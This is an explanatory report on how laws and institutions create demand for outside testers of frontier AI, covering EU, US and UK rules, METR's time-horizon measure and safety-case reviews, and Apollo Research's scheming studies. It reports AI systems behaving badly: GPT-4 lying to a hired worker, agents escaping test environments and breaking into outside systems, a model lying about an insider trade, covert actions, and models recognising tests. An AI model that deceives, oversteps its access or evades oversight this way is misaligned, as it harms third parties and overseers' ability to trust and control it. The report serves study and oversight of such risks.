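The American and British institutes both depend on agreements that a developer can leave. A law could remove that option, but it would create customers for outside evaluators only if developers couldn't do all the testing themselves and if ignoring the law cost them more than obeying it. By December 2026 the European Union had come closest to meeting both conditions. California and New York required developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but not to use any, and Britain had proposals but no law.

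### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk, and the European Commission can add others. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including red teaming, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025.

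None of these provisions requires outside testers. The Act's documentation rules mention both internal and external red teaming, so a company could apparently comply using only its own employees.

The requirement for outside evaluators comes from a separate document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

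According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, an early draft would have had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and other evaluators. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The final version still calls for outside evaluators but allows two exceptions (Appendix 3.5).

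A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the whole process. This mostly depends on how the two models compare on benchmarks and in design. The exception suits a company releasing a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It should be hard to use for the company's most capable model yet, where outside testing matters most.

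The other exception applies if the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception makes the duty weakest when evaluators are scarce, which is when new evaluation firms most need customers. A reluctant company could also offer terms that no evaluator would accept, but it would have to justify the lack of outsiders in its report to the AI Office.

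Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience testing models, and good security. In return they get a lot of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists a model's reasoning traces, the version with the fewest safeguards, and some of the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. Industry lobbyists had objected to this level of access during the drafting because developers were used to giving a few chosen assessors much less.

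### The AI Office as employer and customer

The AI Office needs people who can judge whether a company's tests were sound. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technology specialists. The number who could run an evaluation would therefore be far smaller. The Commission advertised the specialist posts for contract agents, who are EU employees on limited terms.

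The office has some testers of its own. In July 2025 it was one of three members of the international network of government institutes that tested AI agents for a joint cybersecurity exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose fields include capability evaluation, cyber offence and measuring computing power. Panel members can alert the authorities to systemic risks and help with evaluation methods, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), which has two researchers on the panel.

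The AI Office turned to contractors for most of the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the tender at €9.08 million. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety groups to bid, breaks the total down as follows.

| Lot | Value | Announced contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, leading a consortium |
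| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red teaming |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with partners |
| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | – |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes much the same work for contractors on each of the first five lots. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could occur and how much risk is too much. They then build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for using them. They also brief the office regularly and run harder evaluations on request, such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

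The new tests will be private to the Commission, so other researchers can't check them.

The contracts are small. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a three-year project, so Lot 1 is worth about €600,000 a year. If an evaluator costs €150,000 a year including overheads, that pays for four people across three consortium members and three subcontractors. One of the members, SecureBio, already had a contract from the US centre for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). The work on sociotechnical risks also lasts about three years, to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group.

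If the other lots run for the same period, the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year, enough to pay for about 20 people. This is around 4% of the UK institute's funding. But the contractors have to meet only part of Europe's demand for testing, because developers are supposed to commission most of it under the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For its first year, the AI Office could only encourage companies to comply. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the provider to reduce the risks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe €600 million, far more than an outside evaluation costs.

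The AI Office started by sending AI companies letters requesting information. Mätzler dates the first to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent them to more than 30 companies on 1 September. The later date is probably when the requests became public, since the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing that day, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some of the letters concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

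In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The subjects included external evaluation, security and the monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered about two incidents weren't enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. In one incident an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations.

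Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, while these agents caused damage during tests. If internal testing falls outside the Act, as the companies think, a developer could run a dangerous model for months before it needed an outside evaluator.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. By early December, however, it had apparently not recalled a model or fined anyone under these powers. The AI Office has used the mildest of them, but it hasn't yet shown what happens to a signatory that skips outside evaluation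 without a good excuse, so it is too early to know how seriously companies will take Appendix 3.5.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

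SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and to state in its summary how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none seems to comply by saying so. The duty may still have some effect, because a company whose rivals all name an outside evaluator might not want to admit it had none. But this reputational pressure works only if customers, journalists or investors read the documents.

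SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits. A draft of SB 53, a later California bill, would have required audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53, including in its treatment of third parties. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that office hires people who can judge test reports, it may create more demand for empirical safety skills than the disclosure rules do.

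| Rule | Applies to | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Permitted |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Required, with two exceptions |
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Developer must describe any it uses |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Developer must describe any it uses |

A developer that sells in Europe and America will probably write one set of documents for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, and has a section on independent external assessors. If companies work this way, they may all follow the strictest rule, and the American laws would then make public some of the outside testing done because of the EU Code.

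At the federal level, Trump's June order left developers free to refuse early access. Mills reports that Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### The British proposals of November 2026

Britain has the best-known government testers but cannot require anyone to use them. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute wouldn't get to test either company's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

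A House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into AI security risks in October. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the institute and senior officials. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) quotes the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complaining that the officials admitted the government hadn't decided how or when to act.

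*Guardrails for growth*, a report the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British rules. The right-hand column of the table below is an estimate of who would get work if Parliament closed each gap.

| Gap | Likely new work |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | People who model risks |
| No legal power to get access to models | Testers at the institute or a regulator |
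| No independent verification of safety claims | Third-party evaluators |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Security engineers |
| No duty to prove safety before release | Developers' own testers, perhaps outsiders too |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Incident investigators |
| No power to restrict or stop deployment | Regulators and lawyers |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release, as with open weights | Testers, before release |
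| Inadequate liability and compensation | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Very little for testers |

The gaps in access and independent verification are separate, and closing them would help different organizations. A power of access would mostly strengthen the institute, which already has the staff. A duty to have safety claims verified would create customers for private and nonprofit evaluators, much as financial reporting rules do for accountants. The committee would probably also welcome this duty for economic reasons, since it thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

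Eleven days later the institute's directors wrote to tell the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes their view that today's methods have "significant limitations".

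If de Zoete and Burnikell are right, an evaluator can find some dangers in a frontier model but can't certify that it is safe, so certification would be a strange aim for compulsory testing. A law could still require the tests and let a regulator act on bad results, but it would be a mistake to let developers treat a lack of bad results as permission.

Burnham published the letter on 30 November and called for an international agreement on four principles, which he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. As the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out, they are:

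- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third principle matters most for evaluators, but it leaves open who the experts are, who pays them and what happens if a developer refuses. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he didn't announce a law to settle these questions. The institute is supposed to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If those standards specify outside testing in detail, other countries could copy the wording into their own laws.

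### Keeping the institute separate from a regulator

There are good reasons not to make the UK institute a regulator, although giving it the power to demand models and block releases might be the simplest way to close the gap in access. The committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

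One argument for separating testing from enforcement is that company researchers will discuss a half-understood weakness more freely with fellow researchers than with an inspector who can fine their employer. British aviation already has this separation, with the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finding out why a plane crashed, without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulating the airlines. The argument is weaker than it was a year ago, though, because companies have reportedly started withholding models from an institute that can't punish them.

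Method is a better reason. 

A regulator has to treat companies alike and defend its decisions in court, so it tends to prefer fixed tests with clear pass marks. A research body is freer to drop a test once models become too capable for it, and to admit that a result is uncertain. The institute's cyber evaluation, which used two ranges and ten runs per model, was useful research, but a company's lawyers would find many weaknesses in it if a regulator used it to justify a ban.

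The institute also does risky work itself. In July 2026, agents in its tests attacked a real software project. If Britain starts to regulate how developers contain such tests, someone outside the institute should inspect it.

If the regulator and the institute are separate, the regulator would have to either rely on the institute's judgement or compete with it for the same few technical staff. The most workable arrangement is probably for the regulator to have the power to demand access and stop a release, while the institute runs the tests and publishes its findings. Companies would still be somewhat less candid with the institute, because they would know that a bad result might reach the regulator.

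### One clause, from the law to a job

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code shows how a rule creates paid work. Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to release its most capable model yet, and its own tests suggest that the model can answer many questions about dangerous viruses.

The company first checks whether it is exempt from appointing an outside evaluator. Its model beats all earlier ones on biology benchmarks, so the model can't count as similarly safe. Several organisations answer the company's public call, so the company can't claim a lack of evaluators either and has to appoint one.

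The evaluator might assign five people for six weeks:

- a virologist, to write realistic tasks and judge whether the answers would work
- two engineers, to run the model, improve its prompts and tools, and read the transcripts
- a statistician, to design the comparison and work out the uncertainty
- a manager, to handle security, contracts and the final report

At €150,000 a year each, their time costs about €87,000, plus computing. The Code requires the company to provide access, time and other resources but sets no fee. The company would normally pay, unless a nonprofit covers its own costs or a government institute does the work free. A company that pays also chooses its evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to please the company.

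The Code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. If signatories released 15 models a year that didn't qualify for an exception, and each needed a separate evaluation for every risk, that would be 60 evaluations. If each evaluation took 30 person-weeks, the work would employ about 40 people full time and cost around €5 million a year. If the teams were twice as big and worked twice as long, it would employ 160 people. On these invented figures, the clause could support tens of jobs, or perhaps a couple of hundred, in a field of about 600 technical researchers.

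Only two of the five people on the virus team need to be language-model engineers, but they would be the hardest to replace, because they could move to the cyber evaluation next month and the virologist couldn't. None of the five needs to be a theorist. Under SB 53, an employee could meet the same company's duty on outside testing by writing a sentence saying that the company had done none.

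## METR: a nonprofit evaluator that developers and governments rely on

METR (pronounced "meter", for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit and an obvious choice for developers that need an outside evaluator. It won't take money from developers and is funded by donations and a little public money. Governments use its measurements of AI progress, and several AI companies have shown it safety evidence that they don't release to the public.

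### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started METR in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, under the name ARC Evals. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could operate without its developer by copying itself to other computers, acquiring money and avoiding shutdown.

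The researchers gave GPT-4 a simple scaffold that let it run commands, and broke the question into smaller tasks, such as writing a phishing message aimed at a particular person or setting up a language model on a new server. In the most famous test, GPT-4 needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. A researcher operated the website for GPT-4, so the test showed that the model would lie to finish a task, but not that it could have hired the worker alone.

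GPT-4 completed some of the small tasks but failed the larger one. The team hadn't trained it for the tasks and never had access to the final version, so the failure was fairly weak evidence about the model OpenAI released.

The British taskforce took on ARC Evals as a partner later that year, and by the end of 2023 the team had become a separate nonprofit called METR. The team also helped develop the idea that a company should decide in advance which safeguards to add when tests show that a model has reached a given capability level. Many developers have since adopted such policies, which gives them a reason to keep testing.

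METR lists at least 27 technical staff and six people in operations, so its technical team is about a quarter the size of the UK institute's. Barnes has said that METR's work is limited mainly by its ability to hire excellent researchers and engineers. She attributes this partly to fundraising, because "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes each hire more expensive.

### Donations and free computing

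METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme run by the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss of control, which was covered by one lot in the office's 2025 tender. The UK institute and the AI Office are thus two of the public bodies that both use METR's expertise and help fund it.

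METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes had previously written that METR would consider gifts from individual employees, but not from senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule may reduce METR's donations, since Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 presumably made many potential donors much richer.

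METR does accept access to models and large numbers of free tokens from companies. Testing a model on the 228 tasks that Fithian (2026) analysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* would cost about $46,000, assuming eight attempts per task, five million tokens per attempt and a price of $5 per million tokens. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the UK institute's limit for its hardest cyber tests, the same test would cost over $900,000. METR could probably pay for its own tokens on short tasks, but it depends more on the companies as the tasks get longer.

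### How the time horizon works

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, based on how long those tasks take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using two existing sets of software and machine-learning tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks.

METR starts by timing people with relevant expertise on the tasks. A model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

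p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and b controls how quickly that chance falls each time the task length doubles. The US centre used this kind of curve to rate GLM-5.2, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' results.

Suppose METR has ten tasks of each length below, and a model attempts every task eight times.

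| Human time | Successes in 80 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 76 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 58 | 73% |
| 4 hours | 22 | 28% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 5% |

The fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length of two hours, which is the model's 50% time horizon. An employer might care more about the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is only about 45 minutes on the same curve.

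The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish it in ten minutes. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs.

In 2025 the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. It published its latest update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

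### Where the measure breaks down

The method needs tasks that the model fails. If a newer model in the example succeeded on 95% of the four-hour tasks and 80% of the 16-hour tasks, its curve would cross 50% beyond the longest task, so the horizon would have to be extrapolated.

In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon measure took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. If the horizon doubles every four months, the interval covers over a year of AI progress, so METR could say little about whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of a rival released the same season.

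The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but measuring how long they take people is expensive. Paying three experts $100 an hour to attempt one 40-hour task would cost $12,000, and some of them might fail. METR has therefore often estimated the human time for long tasks instead of measuring it. The November update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Models are more likely to fail these tasks, but the human times are less certain.

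*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave harder tasks to better experts, that could still distort the trend, because long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

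The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady line on METR's chart could hide large changes in how fast models are improving.

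The measure also favours tasks that a computer can mark, and companies can train models on such tasks more easily. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore looked beyond the usual tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A model that can finish a week of programming apparently can't yet do this basic part of METR's work. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

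### Use by governments and forecasters

Bengio and colleagues used METR's figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries support. They told policymakers that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Because "reliably" meant 80% of the time, the figure was much lower than the time horizons in headlines, which were based on a 50% success rate. The measure probably spread mainly because a minister can understand half an hour of a programmer's work without knowing what any benchmark contains.

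The UK institute used METR's method as well as its numbers. It estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The method therefore created some work outside machine learning, for the security experts whom the institute timed.

Forecasters use the chart to argue about policy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, calling the measure the best available for predicting when very capable AI will arrive. The article objects that people often share the chart to imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Software tasks with clear instructions are weak evidence for that. The chart is more useful to a government planning for cyberattacks than to one planning for unemployment among lawyers.

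### The October 2026 review

METR now also reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe harmful tendencies that show up across many situations. Others concern whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent harm if those claims were wrong.

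On 20 October, METR published its review of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusion.

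METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

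The reason the risk is low matters because that reason may not last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned and, if misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe without anyone stopping it. The overall risk is then 0.1%. If the next model is equally likely to be misaligned but the second chance rises to 50%, the overall risk is 5%. A company whose safety case depends on its models being weak therefore has to rebuild the case as they improve.

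### The redactions

METR had much closer access to Anthropic's work for its next assessment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

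METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the question for 11 weeks, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

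Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That worry is sensible, since a faster race could increase the danger METR was assessing, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same explanation.

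METR had at least negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know they are mostly trusting METR's judgement.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how a public report can be less informative than a private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two, and it thought it might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its estimate, but many readers would have assumed a figure closer to 1.5.

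In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. In February and March, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine whether AI agents inside the companies might operate outside their developers' control. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive than the subject of that pilot.

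Some critics think METR is too close to the companies to be much of a check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that ties like these could disqualify a financial auditor. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others attack evaluators for links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety.

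METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that friendship hasn't stopped it from speaking out. Its lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an AI company can remove its evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. Commercial evaluators have the problem that their customers are the companies they assess. METR avoids this, but it still needs the companies' permission to see anything confidential.

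### Reviewing an argument

While a tester wants to know what a model does, a safety case reviewer has to judge whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence and identify what the company left out.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also found a gap in the reasoning, because AI could make research much faster, and so more dangerous, well before automating it completely.

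People can find these mistakes without running a language model. A survey researcher would know, for example, that if none of 15 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can replace a researcher, the true share among all employees could still be as high as 18%. An economist might be best at separating the effect of AI on a company's progress from the effect of hiring more people. METR has an economist, Tom Cunningham, on its technical staff.

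Still, the reviewers needed test results. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low partly because its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields.

Reviewers also have to know what to ask for. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR followed up on the draft's arguments and got additional confidential evidence from Anthropic, in writing and in conversation. This work is closer to auditing or investigative journalism than to machine learning. It is also harder to teach to new graduates, who can learn a lot from reading transcripts but may not notice when a company's explanation sounds wrong.

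Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Because another group can't repeat 15 confidential interviews the way it can rerun a published test, readers have to rely partly on the reviewer's reputation.

Theorists who are good at finding hidden assumptions in proofs might do well at this if they learn enough about monitoring and model training to judge the evidence. They may eventually have to compete with AI. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August report, but METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that human reviewers still have an advantage.

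## Companies and nonprofits that test models under contract

METR's refusal to take money from AI developers is unusual. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report that outside evaluators are generally funded by a mix of donations and payments from the companies they assess. The paper estimates that the whole workforce is a few hundred people, including the staff of government institutes. Most private evaluators specialise in one kind of risk, and their contracts show which skills developers and governments will pay for.

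### Apollo Research

Apollo Research started in London in May 2023. It mainly tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The British taskforce made Apollo a partner within months. For the Bletchley summit, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model, working as a stock trader under pressure, made an insider trade in a simulated market. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes how the model lied about the trade and kept lying when asked directly. The UK institute then hired Apollo to build evaluations of deception, according to Apollo Research (2024). British officials were among Apollo's earliest customers, but it had chosen its subject before working with them.

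By the end of 2024 Apollo Research had income from foundations, governments and AI companies, but it was still short of money. It had tested OpenAI's o1 before release, worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. Its *18-month update* (2024) says that its reserves averaged nine months of spending and that fundraising took its leaders away from technical work. They wanted donors who would commit a seven-figure sum every year, partly so that Apollo could pay "less uncompetitive salaries". Brundage and colleagues estimated Apollo's staff at 15 to 20.

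In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investment and make a profit but commits to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explains that demand for its work was growing and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first round of investment. Apollo bought the rights to its earlier research from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. It also reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of everything else. That director can object but presumably can't outvote the other two.

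The investors' money pays for Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents that write code and blocks them when they do something dangerous, such as leaking a password. Evaluations have become less central to Apollo's work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks them second to research on how scheming arises in training, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. The question of how scheming arises is more fundamental than those most customers ask, but Apollo still studies it by experimenting on language models.

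### A study of covert actions

Apollo's best-known study with a developer is *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a collaboration with OpenAI. Nobody can observe a hidden aim directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. They ran models through dozens of scenarios, according to dig.watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all showed some behaviour consistent with scheming.

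The researchers then tried a training method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Covert actions fell by a factor of up to 30, according to the news article *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*. A 30-fold reduction would, for example, take a model from acting covertly in 12% of scenarios to 0.4%.

The training may have caused this large drop by making the models more honest, or by making them behave better whenever they suspected a test. The researchers warned that the models' awareness of their situation could distort the results. A covert action is also an imperfect sign of scheming, since a model might leave something out through carelessness.

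### Models that recognise tests

In up to a third of Apollo's scheming tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. Anthropic found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% as it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and treats them as minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

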